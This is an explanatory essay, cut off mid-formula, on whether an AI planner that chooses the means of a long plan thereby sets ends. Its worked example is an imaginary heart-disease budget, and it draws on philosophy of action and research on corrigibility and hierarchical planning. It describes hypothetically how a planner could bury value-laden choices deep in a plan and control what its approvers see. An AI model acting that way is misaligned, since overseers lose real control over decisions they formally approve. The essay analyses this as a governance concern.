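# Subgoals in long AI plans: who sets the ends when AI chooses the means

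## What does it mean for people to set the goals and an AI to choose the means?

One proposal for working with very capable AI systems is that people set the goals and the AI finds the means. A government might ask for fewer road deaths, or a company for a cheaper battery. The AI would then work out the steps, carry out many of them and report back.

One objection to this proposal is that whoever chooses the means in a long plan also chooses some of the goals. A plan that runs for years contains intermediate objectives, allocations of money and tradeoffs between groups of people, and everyone working at lower levels takes many of these as given.

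### Ends, means and the levels of a plan

An end is something that someone pursues for its own sake, or treats as fixed while choosing other things to serve it. A means is something that someone chooses because it serves an end. For example, a hospital manager whose director demands shorter waiting lists may not care about waiting lists at all. But shortening them is still an end in the second sense, because the manager treats that objective as fixed for as long as the job lasts and chooses everything else to serve it.

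A subgoal is an objective within a plan that the planner adopts to serve a higher goal. It is a means to that goal, but it may be the only goal that the people working on it hear about. The planner is the person or AI system that fills in the plan, and the approver is the person or body with the right to accept or reject it.

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe worked out how the parts of an action are connected by repeatedly asking "Why?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* gives the example of a cook who, when asked why she is chopping nuts, answers that she is making a salad. Candace Vogler, who builds on Anscombe, treats the end as the point where the action stops, and a step makes sense if it leads toward that point. Once the salad is finished, the cook no longer has a reason to chop.

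Asking "Why?" about a step in a plan leads up toward the stated goal, and asking "How?" leads down to the steps that carry it out. A choice's level is the number of steps it sits below the goal, so it takes three answers to "Why?" to get from a level 3 choice to the goal. In refinement, the planner moves down the plan by replacing an item with more detailed steps. For example, "make the salad" becomes "chop the nuts, slice three persimmons, add the watercress, toss with the dressing", and each of those steps could be refined further.

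### The proposal and its appeal

The division is appealing because people who want something often know very little about how to get it. A health minister can judge whether fewer deaths would be worth the money without knowing the right dose of a blood thinner. If people decide what matters, they keep control of the important part and the AI supplies the skill. Responsibility also stays where it was, since voters can still remove the minister who chose the goal. The arrangement takes much less of people's attention too, because they can state a goal in a sentence, while making every choice under it could take years.

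The idea is much older than AI. In book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that "We deliberate not about ends but about how to achieve ends". A doctor does not ask whether he should heal, or an orator whether he should persuade. Each assumes the end and works backwards from it. If several means would achieve it, he looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, he asks how to bring that about, and so on until he reaches something he can do himself. This is a fair description of refinement. Aristotle compares it to analysing a construction in geometry, where the last step found is the first one carried out. He adds that on important questions we call in others to help, because we distrust our own ability to decide.

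How far Aristotle's remark supports the modern proposal depends partly on translation. W. D. Ross's version of the *Nicomachean Ethics* uses the blunter wording "not about ends but about means". Wiggins's *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980) distinguishes instruments for reaching an end from constituents that partly make it up, and scholars dispute whether deliberating about constituents is deliberating about the end itself.

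A simpler difference is also that Aristotle's doctor works out the treatment for an end he already has. If he finds partway through that "healing" a patient could mean giving her a longer life or a less painful one, he settles the question himself, guided by whatever made him want to heal people in the first place. Under the proposal for AI, people set the goal and the AI chooses the means, so the AI meets the same ambiguity in a goal that someone else set.

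Something close to this division already exists in AI research. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's human researchers provide direction, supervision and judgment, while AI agents (systems that use tools over many steps to pursue a goal) carry out assignments.

The newest measurement of how much AI agents can do unaided comes from the evaluation nonprofit METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, gives the result as tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is the time a person would need, not the time the agent takes, and it holds for work with checkable answers. None of the evaluations that the models designed were useful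 to METR's staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own, and Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed four times in five only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

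### A plan to cut deaths from heart disease

Suppose a regional health service tells an AI planner to cut deaths from heart disease by a quarter in ten years, on a fixed budget. The region and all the figures that follow are imaginary. The health service's instruction is the stated goal, at level 0, and the planner has to make choices at each of five levels below it.

| Level | What the planner must decide | What it picks | What it could have picked |
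|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevention or treatment | Some of each, with the split revised every year according to results | Hospital treatment only |
| 2 | Which programmes | Screening for high blood pressure and cholesterol; home nursing for heart failure | Help to stop smoking; more heart surgeons |
| 3 | Whom to target | Screening for people aged 40 to 74; nursing for patients of 75 and over | The poorest districts first |
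| 4 | What to count | Deaths from heart disease before the age of 75 | Deaths from heart disease at any age |
| 5 | Staffing and eligibility rules | Weekday clinics for people registered with a family doctor | Evening clinics open to anyone |

The alternatives in the last column make this a tree, because each would have led to its own branches. If the planner had picked help with smoking at level 2, it would instead have had to decide at level 3 which smokers to approach and how.

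The choice at level 4 looks like bookkeeping, and a planner could have respectable reasons for it. People of 85 often die with several illnesses at once, which makes it hard to say which one was the cause. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents that work through long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state together with a checkable criterion for completion. The health service supplied the end state and most of a criterion, "a quarter", but did not say a quarter of which deaths, so the planner has to choose.

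Suppose 2,000 people in the region die of heart disease each year, 600 of them before the age of 75 and 1,400 at 75 or older. The budget is £40 million a year for two programmes, home nursing and screening, and neither can usefully spend more than £30 million. Each million spent on home nursing prevents 15 deaths a year, all among people aged 75 and over, while each million spent on screening prevents five, all among people under 75.

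If the planner counts deaths at all ages, it has to reduce them by 500. Nursing prevents three times as many deaths as screening for the same money, so the planner funds nursing to its limit first and spends what is left on screening. If it counts only deaths before 75, it has to reduce them by 150. Nursing contributes nothing to that total, so the whole reduction has to come from screening, which prevents five deaths per £1 million and therefore takes the full £30 million.

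| | Counting all ages | Counting only under 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Home nursing, for people of 75 and over | £30 million | £10 million |
| Screening, for people aged 40 to 74 | £10 million | £30 million |
| Deaths prevented at 75 and over | 450 | 150 |
| Deaths prevented under 75 | 50 | 150 |
| Fall in the deaths that the planner counts | 25% (500 of 2,000) | 25% (150 of 600) |
| Fall in all deaths from heart disease | 25% (500 of 2,000) | 15% (300 of 2,000) |

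Both plans are reported as successes. The counting rule moves £20 million a year from the old to the middle-aged, and 200 more people die each year than under the other rule, although the health service's instruction doesn't mention age. The rule is at level 4, but it affects level 1 because the planner revises the split between prevention and treatment according to the results it counts.

The second plan may not be a mistake, because it could give people more years of life even though it prevents fewer deaths. Suppose that a person saved by screening lives another 20 years on average, and a person saved by nursing lives another four. The first plan, which counts deaths at all ages, then yields 2,800 extra years of life for each year of spending (450 × 4 plus 50 × 20), and the second, which counts only deaths under 75, yields 3,600 (150 × 4 plus 150 × 20). Some members of the public would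 prefer the second plan, and others would think it unfair to the old. Medical skill is enough to work out these numbers, but not to decide which plan the health service should choose.

The planner in the example has not malfunctioned either. Chen and colleagues list several ways agents fail on long tasks, including losing track of an earlier decision and drifting away from their original goal. Those are serious problems, but a planner without them would still have to decide which deaths to count.

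Smaller choices can work the same way. Weekday clinics cost less to staff, but people who lose pay when they take a morning off have trouble getting to them, and many of those people have high blood pressure. A scheduler's rule for saving on overtime, one level below the counting rule, therefore helps determine who benefits from the screening programme.

### The argument, and the question about approval

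The example fits a general argument, which runs as follows.

1. The goal that people state for a long plan leaves many points open, and plans with very different results would all meet it as worded.
2. The planner cannot act until it has closed those points, which it does by refinement: it picks subgoals, target groups, measures and rules.
3. Some of these choices function as ends. Those who work on the plan treat them as fixed and choose other things to serve them, and the choices settle who gains, who loses and what counts as success.
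4. Whoever makes a choice that functions as an end sets an end, at whatever level of the plan the choice sits.
5. Under the proposed division of labour, the AI planner makes many of these choices.
6. So under the proposed division of labour, the AI planner sets some of the ends.

Someone who wants to keep the division might challenge the first premise by saying the health service should write a better goal. Adding "at all ages" would rule out the second plan, but it would not settle the clinic hours, whether a death from a stroke counts, or whether the planner may close a rural hospital to pay for the nurses. The health service could keep adding clauses, but a goal detailed enough to settle every such question would amount to the whole plan, and people would be doing the planning.

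The argument depends most on the third premise, which philosophers dispute. A planner that would drop the counting rule once it stopped serving the goal arguably never had that rule as an end. The fifth premise is a factual claim about who decides what. Researchers can measure this, and a different arrangement could make the premise false.

Someone could accept this whole argument and still reply, more practically, that people do not have to make every choice themselves because they can inspect the finished plan and refuse it. We hold a minister responsible for a budget they signed, even though they did not choose each line of it.

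Suppose the health service's board receives a 400-page plan from the AI planner, with the counting rule on page 212. The members read the summary, see the goal they set and a credible way to reach it, and vote in favour. The board had the right to reject the plan, so it had formal authority over everything in it, including the £20 million a year that moves between age groups. It is much less clear that the board had real authority, meaning effective control, over the decision to move that money, because its members may not have noticed that the plan contained it.

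If the summary had explained both counting rules and their effects, the board members could have debated them and voted, and their approval would clearly have covered the choice. But the choice was on page 212 of 400, and the planner, or whoever wrote the summary, decided which pages the board would hear about. The proposal leaves unclear whether people can meaningfully approve a plan when the choices that decide its results lie many levels below the goal they stated.

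## Is choosing a subgoal a way of choosing an end?

Whether an AI planner sets some of the ends depends on whether choices inside a plan can function as ends. When the planner in the heart-disease example decides to count only deaths before age 75, it may have chosen an end, or it may only have chosen a means to an end that the health service already chose.

Calling this target an end could mean that people value it for itself, or only that it determines what they pursue and what they give up for it. Either can be true without the other. The hospital manager who doesn't care about waiting lists still treats his target as fixed, and a nurse may enjoy her patients' company for its own sake even if that has no effect on how the hospital spends its budget.

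The argument about AI depends only on the claim about what a subgoal determines. Much of the philosophical dispute is over a separate claim about what people value for its own sake, so it matters which of the two claims each argument supports.

### Causes and constituents

Wiggins distinguishes instruments from constituents. An instrument brings about an end by cause and effect, as a cloak keeps a cold person warm or a drug relieves pain. In both examples, the end is specific and settled before anyone looks for a way to reach it. A constituent is something whose existence itself counts as wholly or partly reaching the end.

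In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (2008) imagines waking up, wanting some aerobic exercise and deciding to run two miles. He calls the run a constitutive end, because it is a constituent of getting exercise rather than a cause of it. He describes the wish for exercise as schematic, because nobody can act on it until they have picked a form of exercise. He could ride a stationary bicycle instead, and to decide he would ask which is easier on his knees, which takes less time and whether the noise would bother the neighbours. If those questions don't settle it, he should just pick one.

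Home nursing is a means to the health service's goal, as the drug is a means to relieving pain. The service would have no reason to pay for it if it didn't prevent deaths. But when screening prevents a death at the age of 60, that is already part of the plan's success rather than a means to it. So when the planner picks a counting rule, it decides which events make up the end before it looks for ways to bring them about.

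Whether choosing a subgoal amounts to choosing an end depends on how well the alternatives can substitute for each other. Someone who wants exercise loses very little if she ends up cycling. Deaths at 60 and deaths at 80 can't substitute for each other, because different people die.

Wiggins also discusses Aristotle's remark that people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions do. He thinks this makes sense only if choices relate to different specifications of a person's end, so that a bad person's choices show what he wrongly takes the end to be. By the same reasoning, a reader who found the under-75 rule in the plan could infer that the planner thinks heart disease matters most when it kills people early. That inference is shaky, since the planner may have picked the rule because death certificates for the very old are unreliable. Either way, the rule moves money from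 the old to the middle-aged, so it can determine who benefits even when it reveals nothing about what the planner values.

### Making a vague end definite

Henry Richardson's theory of practical reasoning centers on specification, the step from a vague end to a more definite one. *Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) defines specification as a relation between two ends, or between two norms (rules of conduct), and distinguishes it from the more familiar deduction and end-means reasoning. In deduction, someone applies a rule that already covers the case. For example, if every heart death counts and this was a heart death, then it counts. In end-means reasoning, someone looks for a way to achieve the end. Specification is possible because the ends and norms we start with are not "absolute", meaning that they need not apply strictly to every possible act. Most people who say that one shouldn't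 lie have not thought about surprise parties, and when they do, they make the rule more definite.

In the preceding chapter of the same book, *Ends in deliberation*, Richardson describes an end as something central to deliberation about what to do. The manager's waiting-list target is an end in nearly this sense, because of the part it plays in his reasoning.

A more definite end usually adds details about who, when or how, and any plan that achieves it should also achieve the original. "Cut deaths from heart disease at every age by a quarter, without closing a rural hospital" clearly specifies the health service's goal, because a plan that did this would also meet the goal as written. "Cut deaths before 75 by a quarter" is a harder case, because the plan that meets this target reduces all deaths from heart disease by only 15%. If the health service meant deaths at any age, the planner has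 replaced its goal. If the service had no particular deaths in mind, the planner has made its goal definite. Either way, the planner has changed what counts as achieving the end, which finding a cheaper supplier of blood-pressure monitors wouldn't do.

Richardson's doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), argues that a person can specify an end without being arbitrary by choosing the specification that fits best with all of their ends, with the help of a trained eye for the situation. This gives a defender of the division of labour a good reply. The health service has ends besides cutting deaths. If it has promised to treat patients of all ages equally, for example, counting deaths at all ages fits its ends better than the under-75 rule. The defender could fairly say that a planner looking for the best fit was working out what the health service already wanted.

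The reply works for only some choices. The dissertation is about individuals deliberating over their own ends, while a health service has a board whose members may disagree about whether an extra year of life matters more at 60 than at 80. The planner would also have to know about ends that nobody wrote down. And two specifications may fit equally well, so someone would still have to choose between them.

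Richardson also considers the objection that his conclusion is a "purely verbal victory". A sceptic could agree that people can deliberate about ends but deny that reasoning which changes an end can be rational. If the sceptic is right, no amount of intelligence makes the planner better qualified than anyone else to choose a counting rule, and the case for leaving that choice to it, which rested on its skill, fails. If Richardson is right, a skilled planner might specify the goal very well, but it would still be shaping the end.

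Medical ethics has tried specification in practice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress wrote the field's most influential textbook around the four principles of autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. According to Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, they told readers in early editions to balance conflicting principles, but in later ones they make the principles more specific and balance only where a conflict remains. Furlan quotes Richardson's complaint that balancing by intuition is arbitrary and has no rational grounding.

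Furlan, however, doubts that specification can ever be complete. He defends the uncodifiability thesis, according to which nobody can list all the exceptions to moral principles in a finite or reasonable way. If that's right, whoever was dealing with a case would always have to do some of the specifying, however carefully the health service worded its instruction. Furlan writes about moral principles in general, and a target for heart disease is much narrower than justice. But the points the target leaves open, such as how to treat the old and people who can't take a morning off work, are matters of justice too.

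### Finding out what the end is while weighing the means

The title of Aurel Kolnai's paper *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) contradicts Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about how to achieve our ends. Sylvan (2020), in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, lists Kolnai and Bernard Williams as holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

The heart-disease plan shows why someone might think so. A planner that works out how many deaths each programme prevents per £1 million has learned something about the world but hasn't yet decided anything. It still has to choose between saving 15 people aged 75 and over and saving five younger ones, which is a question about ends. On this view, most of what we call choosing the means is research, and once the research is done, the only thing left to reason about is what to want.

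This view goes too far as an account of every choice. Someone who knows everything about two equally good printers still has to order the leaflets from one of them, but it would be odd to call that reasoning about her ends. Kolnai's position is also unusual. Sylvan names several philosophers, including Candace Vogler, who accept that some practical reasoning isn't about means but still assume that reasoning about means is a central case. But the view does identify the point in the plan where more information stops helping, and the planner chooses whom to save after that point.

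The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people usually discover what they want while working out how to get it. He wrote *Means and Ends* (Dewey, 1938) in reply to an essay by Leon Trotsky, the exiled Russian revolutionary, on whether the end justifies the means. The reply, republished after Dewey's death as Dewey (1964), distinguishes the actual outcome of an action from the end-in-view, which is a person's idea of the final consequences, formed by considering which means are most likely to work. Dewey calls the end-in-view "itself a means for directing action". For example, a man's idea of the house he wants to build is distinct from the house itself, and he uses that idea to decide what to do next.

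Dewey complained that Trotsky deduced the right means from a supposed law of history, the class struggle, instead of judging each measure by what it would actually bring about. Dewey thought that people who say the end justifies the means often make a similar mistake, treating their sincere belief in a good end-in-view as an excuse not to check what their methods do.

Dewey's standard also applies to a health plan, where "a quarter fewer deaths" is an end-in-view. Anyone who judged the under-75 plan this way would look beyond its reported success to how many people it saves, 300 a year rather than 500, and how old they are.

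Dewey also held that weighing the means can change the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman who loves ice cream but finds that it gives her stomach aches. She could give it up, take pills, or buy a lactose-free kind. After thinking through what each would be like, she decides that pills would be a bother and that the lactose-free ice cream tastes just as good. From then on she wants the lactose-free kind, so her aim itself has changed. On Dewey's view, she should hold the new aim provisionally too and revise it if it turns out badly.

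A health service might revise its goal in the same way. Its board asks for fewer deaths, sees what nursing and screening each achieve, realises that it really cares about years of life, and rewrites the goal. But in the ice-cream example, the same person has the stomach ache, weighs the options and ends up with the new aim. If people set the goal and an AI finds the means, the AI weighs the options while the board keeps an aim it formed before it knew what the options were. Either nobody revises the aim, or the AI revises it while filling in the plan.

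### Adopting a new end to serve an old one

These arguments all concern making existing ends more definite or revising them. Schmidtz argues that a person's older ends can also give them good reason to adopt a completely new end, which they then pursue for its own sake.

Schmidtz's example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school and comes to care about surgery for itself. He calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends.

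Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another, so Kate can choose medicine in order to have a career without pursuing it as a means to having one. He developed a love of writing, which helped him get a university job, and he may have known at the time that it would. It doesn't follow that he will stop wanting to write when he retires. Whether people keep pursuing an end for the reason they chose it is a question about human psychology, which the definitions of "means" and "end" can't settle.

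He also explains what happens when the original reason disappears. If Kate became a surgeon only for the prestige and one day stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason left to be a surgeon. If she became one to settle on a career, she no longer has that goal to pursue because she has achieved it, but she remains committed to surgery.

Most of the subgoals in the heart-disease plan are unlike Kate's career. Nobody on the board was looking for something to care about, and it's hard to imagine anyone becoming devoted to a counting rule. But a plan could well include a subgoal like Kate's. Suppose the planner finds that screening works better when the staff believe in it, so, purely as a means to its target, it recruits and trains nurses who will come to care about catching heart disease early. Ten years later the target has expired, but the region has several hundred people who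 think early detection matters in itself and who will fight for the screening budget. The planner has then helped to create an end that people hold for its own sake.

This is the clearest way choosing a subgoal could lead to a final end, and it requires people to come to care about the subgoal for its own sake. Schmidtz offers his theory as a description of how someone could rationally choose final ends, and says it's hard to tell whether everyone's ends develop this way. Kate also chose for herself, while the planner would be choosing what other people come to value.

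### The case for keeping means and ends apart

Dewey thought that people revise their ends, and he also rejected the usual division between instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it leads to, and intrinsic value, which it has in itself. He argued that ends and means lie on a continuum and differ only in time, so today's end is a means to something later.

Nissen (1977), in *John Dewey on Means and Ends*, argues that this fails. He objects that the relation between means and ends runs in only one direction. The region pays for nursing to prevent deaths, but nobody would prevent deaths in order to have nursing. He also objects that we don't always prize the means as highly as the end, since a patient can want to recover and still dread the operation. He says Dewey has no place for "external" means, which never become part of what they produce. For example, leaflets that invite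 people to a clinic are thrown away before anyone's life is saved. Nissen adds that Dewey comes close to a utopian belief that means must resemble their ends, and that Dewey confuses a goal with the plan for achieving it.

These are strong objections to the idea that every means is also an end, and they weaken any argument that relies on that idea to show that AI planners set ends. They matter less for the counting rule. Unlike the leaflets, the rule is not external, because the planner's reported result, a quarter fewer deaths, has no definite meaning without it.

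Nissen charges that Dewey confuses goals with plans. The two can be separated when the goal is definite enough to tell whether a plan has achieved it. The health service's goal, fewer deaths from heart disease, isn't that definite until somebody decides whose deaths to count, so the counting rule isn't just part of a plan that the service can replace while keeping the same goal.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky defends a sharp distinction on different grounds. He describes someone who wants chocolate, so she wants to drive to the supermarket, so she wants her car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, she puts the keys down. She wanted the keys only because of what she believed they would lead to, while her desire for chocolate, a terminal value, didn't depend on such a belief.

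He then writes the distinction into a simple model of decision-making. An agent assigns a utility U to each possible outcome o, a number for how good the outcome is. To evaluate an action a, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, and Yudkowsky compares confusing the two to a type error in a computer program. Instrumental values don't appear in the formula for expected utility. They are only a shortcut for long calculations: if getting into the car nearly always leads to the supermarket, a planner can aim at getting into the car and work out the rest later. The planner should abandon the shortcut when it stops working. For example, ripping off the door with a steam shovel would achieve the subgoal of getting into the car, but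 nobody would do that to get to the supermarket.

If the heart-disease plan fits this model, nursing and screening are shortcuts of this kind, and the planner's facts about them belong in P. But U must also include a value for each kind of death. Let w be the value of preventing a death before 75 relative to preventing one at 75 or over. A million pounds is then worth 15 if spent on nursing and 5w if spent on screening, so the planner should fund screening first whenever w is greater than 3. Counting all deaths equally makes w equal to 1. Counting years of life makes it 5, because a person saved by screening gains five times as many years. Counting only deaths before 75 gives deaths at 75 or over no value, so w is in effect infinite.

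The health service's instruction doesn't specify w. Yudkowsky's distinction is sharp once someone has supplied U, and here the planner has to supply part of it. In the model, screening is only a means, but the counting rule is a judgment about how much different people's deaths matter, even though it looks like a technical detail about measurement. The planner could try to infer w from what the health service's members already value, but Yudkowsky warns that people don't know their own values well and can only reconstruct them by error-prone inference.

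A further argument for a difference in kind comes from AI safety research. In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a person who cares about nothing except baking one chocolate cake. She doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. Then she finds that she's out of cocoa powder and sets off to buy some. Now it would be a disaster if the oven melted or she broke the eggs on her way out, because she needs them for the cake. The other subgoals in her plan limit how she can buy the cocoa, but nothing similar limited how she could bake the cake.

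They next imagine a chef who cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant. He doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids wasting any ingredient that might be useful. He works with other chefs, so he puts the eggs back where they will look for them. He also leaves clean plates and counter space free for them, because every dish needs these and they are all working towards the same goal. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction and stay out of people's way. They suggest that researchers might build AI whose goals are all of this limited kind.

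A planner that treated its subgoals like this would be much less dangerous than one that pursued each of them regardless of the consequences. It wouldn't hire every nurse in the region for its screening clinics, and it would keep its records where the home-nursing teams could find them. So the argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that each new subgoal is a new obsession. But such a planner is only a thought experiment so far, and the paper describes training one as something researchers could try.

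The argument also leaves the planner to choose between the old and the middle-aged. Even if it respects every other subgoal, it has to divide £40 million, and each million it spends on screening is a million that nursing doesn't get. The instruction to avoid making other subgoals much harder doesn't specify how much to spend on screening, and the limits depend on the top-level goal. If that goal is the under-75 count, nursing gets only the money that screening can't use.

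People outside the plan have even weaker protection. Wentworth and Lorell admit their chef might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope an AI could avoid this by never depriving anyone of the resources that almost every goal requires, an idea more speculative than the rest of the argument.

### Three tests

The objections show that most subgoals are not ends in the sense of being valued for their own sake. But they don't refute the claim that some subgoals determine what people pursue and what they give up. Three tests help identify which ones do.

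A subgoal is a means rather than an end if the planner would drop it once the reason for it lapsed. This test separates Kate's love of surgery from the car keys. If a new drug made home nursing pointless, a sensible planner would stop paying for nurses, so nursing is a means.

The test is less reassuring for the counting rule. A planner willing to drop the rule still has to find out that it has stopped serving the goal. If screening fails, the planner will see it in the count of deaths. But if the count itself is bad, the planner's results will look fine, because the count determines which results it looks at. A planner can therefore be ready to abandon a subgoal and never find a reason to.

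**Does the subgoal settle a tradeoff that the goal left open?** It does if an alternative would also have met the goal as worded, the two differ in who gains or what someone gives up, and neither the facts nor the approver's known wishes decide between them. The last condition excludes many routine choices. When two printers offer the same leaflets and one costs less, the planner only has to follow the health service's standing preference for saving money.

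Nearly every choice passes this test. Choosing the cheaper printer takes work away from the other printer's staff, and nobody asked the health service how much it cares about them. The test is therefore a matter of degree. The counting rule moves £20 million a year and changes who dies, while the choice of printer affects a few days' work at a small firm. There's no natural line between them, so someone has to decide how large an effect must be before it counts.

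**Does the subgoal define success for other people?** The managers who run the clinics will judge their own work by the targets they receive, and they'll choose staff, equipment and opening hours to meet them. Under the under-75 rule, saving an 80-year-old doesn't count towards the target. The choice of printer doesn't affect how anyone else's work is judged.

A subgoal that settles an open tradeoff acts as an end to the extent that the tradeoff matters. It does so more strongly if it also defines success for others, because they will make their own choices to serve it.

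| Subgoal | Dropped if its reason lapsed? | Settles an open tradeoff? | Defines success for others? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only deaths before 75 | Perhaps, but the planner's results won't reveal the problem | Yes, between the old and the middle-aged | Yes, for the whole programme | Acts as an end |
| Screen people aged 40 to 74 | Yes, if screening stopped working | Yes, over who receives an invitation | Yes, for the clinics | Acts as an end |
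| Train nurses who care about early detection | No, their commitment may outlast the plan | Partly, over what the region funds later | Yes, for the nurses | Can become an end that people hold for itself |
| Open clinics only on weekdays | Yes, if evening staff became cheap | Yes, between lower costs and easier access | Only for the people who draw up rotas | Acts as an end on a small scale |
| Spend £30 million on screening and £10 million on nursing | Yes, if the results changed | No, it follows from the count | Only for budget managers | Mere means, once the count is in place |
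| Order leaflets from the cheaper printer | Yes | No | No | Mere means |

The planner decides who benefits when it chooses which deaths to count, three levels below the budget. After that choice, anyone with the same figures would divide the money the same way, so the budget is only a means, though it looks like the most important decision in the plan.

The result for the printer depends on the alternatives. Suppose the cheaper firm can print only in English and many people in the region with high blood pressure read Punjabi or Polish. Choosing that firm would then determine who can understand the invitation to be screened, although the plan would still describe it as choosing a leaflet supplier.

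## How does a subgoal come to govern the work below it?

The under-75 counting rule takes up a few lines of a 400-page plan, but clinic managers, schedulers and accountants all end up working to it, and so favour the middle-aged without each being told to. The American philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of how one decision can shape so many later ones.

### How a plan shapes later choices

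Bratman set out his account in *Taking Plans Seriously* (reprinted in Millgram's *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*, 2001) and then in his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He starts from the fact that people have little time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Someone who reconsidered every option each morning could never build a house or run a clinic, so people settle some questions early and let the answers guide what they do later.

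Planners make partial plans. The planner in the heart-disease example commits to screening people aged 40 to 74 long before choosing clinic sites or opening hours. On Bratman's view, such gaps have to be filled, because it is irrational to intend an end, know that you must settle on some means to it, and never do so. Once a clinic manager takes on the screening target, she has to decide how many clinics to open, in which towns and on which days. The target doesn't require her to ask whether patients of 80 have enough nurses.

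An adopted plan also removes options before anyone weighs them. Bratman calls this a filter of admissibility. If the manager has committed her nurses to clinics on Tuesdays, a proposal to send them on home visits that day conflicts with her plan, and she will normally dismiss it for that reason alone. She then never compares the two options, even though home nursing prevents three times as many deaths as screening for the same money.

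People also tend not to reopen adopted plans. Reconsidering takes time, and by then other people may have hired staff or signed leases because of the plan. Bratman thinks a sensible person has habits that lead her to reconsider only when something important enough comes up. She may therefore reasonably carry on with a plan that she wouldn't adopt if she were starting today.

He added that adopting a plan doesn't make it a good one. If the planner had no good reason to leave out deaths after 75, deciding to leave them out doesn't create one. The plan determines which options the planner considers, but it doesn't change the strength of the reasons for and against each option. This explains how the clinic manager can follow the counting rule faithfully without believing that a death at 60 matters more than a death at 80.

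In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman and the AI researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for a software agent. The agent discards options that conflict with its existing plans, unless an override lets one through because it looks important enough to justify reconsidering them. The designer has to choose how sensitive the override is, since an agent that reconsiders its plans at every new fact gets little done, and one that never reconsiders them keeps following plans that no longer make sense. The override also works only if the agent receives information that could trigger it. A clinic manager who receives only the count of deaths before 75 has no figure that would prompt her to reconsider the care of patients aged 80.

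### Subgoals that are easy to plan for

Limited thinking time also affects which subgoals people choose. Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs* by asking people to rebuild towers out of virtual blocks. A subgoal was a rectangular part of the tower. Players couldn't move a block after placing it, so a bad start could make the rest of the tower impossible to finish.

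The researchers score a subgoal by the formula

U = P − λC

where P is the share of the tower that the subgoal completes, C is the effort of working out how to build it, and λ is how much the player minds effort. Suppose one subgoal completes 40% of the tower and costs three units of effort, and another completes 30% and costs one. The first scores 0.40 − 3λ and the second 0.30 − λ, so a player whose λ is above 0.05 prefers the second, although it makes less progress.

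Subgoals can greatly reduce the search a planner has to do. A program that planned whole block towers without them had to consider about 1,300 arrangements on average, compared with about nine under the best division into subgoals. But a poor choice of subgoals can lead to a dead end. A simulated planner that considered only its next subgoal reached one on 68% of towers, while a planner that looked one subgoal further ahead did so on 17%.

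Binder and colleagues offered people two starting subgoals that made about equal progress and took about equal effort, but differed in how hard the rest of the tower would then be to plan. In both samples of 100 people, models that counted the later effort predicted choices better than a model that ignored it. People therefore seem to choose subgoals partly to save mental work, including work they haven't reached yet. The models still left much of the behaviour unexplained, and about a quarter of participants said they rarely or never considered later costs. In an earlier experiment, participants picked the easier of two subgoals 73% of the time, but they had been told to, so that result shows only that people can judge effort.

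A player who starts a tower from the left because the left is easier to think about harms nobody. In a health plan, the same preference for easier planning, represented by the term λC, can affect patients. A planner may favor counting deaths before 75 because the records are cleaner and the calculations shorter, but the health service never asked for a plan that was easy to make. An AI planner can search through far more options than a person, but its computation is also finite, so it has to stop searching at some point.

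### Rewarding a unit for following orders

Early AI researchers built the same structure into learning programs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones bring reward. This is slow when the reward comes only after hundreds of steps, so researchers split long tasks between levels.

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, describes a program that learned to find its way through a maze. A manager at the top was responsible for the whole maze, each manager below it for a part, and so on down to the units that took single steps. A manager could order the unit below to move to a neighbouring area or to search the area it was in.

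The lower unit earned its reward for carrying out the order, whether or not the order served the level above. If it disobeyed, it got nothing, even if it happened to bring about what its manager wanted. Dayan and Hinton had a good reason for this rule, because when an order turns out badly, the manager should learn from the mistake and the unit that obeyed should go on obeying. The program eventually explored the maze more efficiently than one without levels. But the lower units couldn't discover that an order was pointless, because their reward was the same either way.

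Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, 2000) breaks a task into a tree of subtasks. Each subtask has its own stopping point and can have its own reward. In one example, a taxi must collect a passenger and then deliver her. Both steps use the subtask "drive to a given place", so the program needs to learn it only once.

MAXQ calculates the value of choosing a subtask *a* within a larger task *p* as

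Q(p, a) = V(a) + C(p, a)

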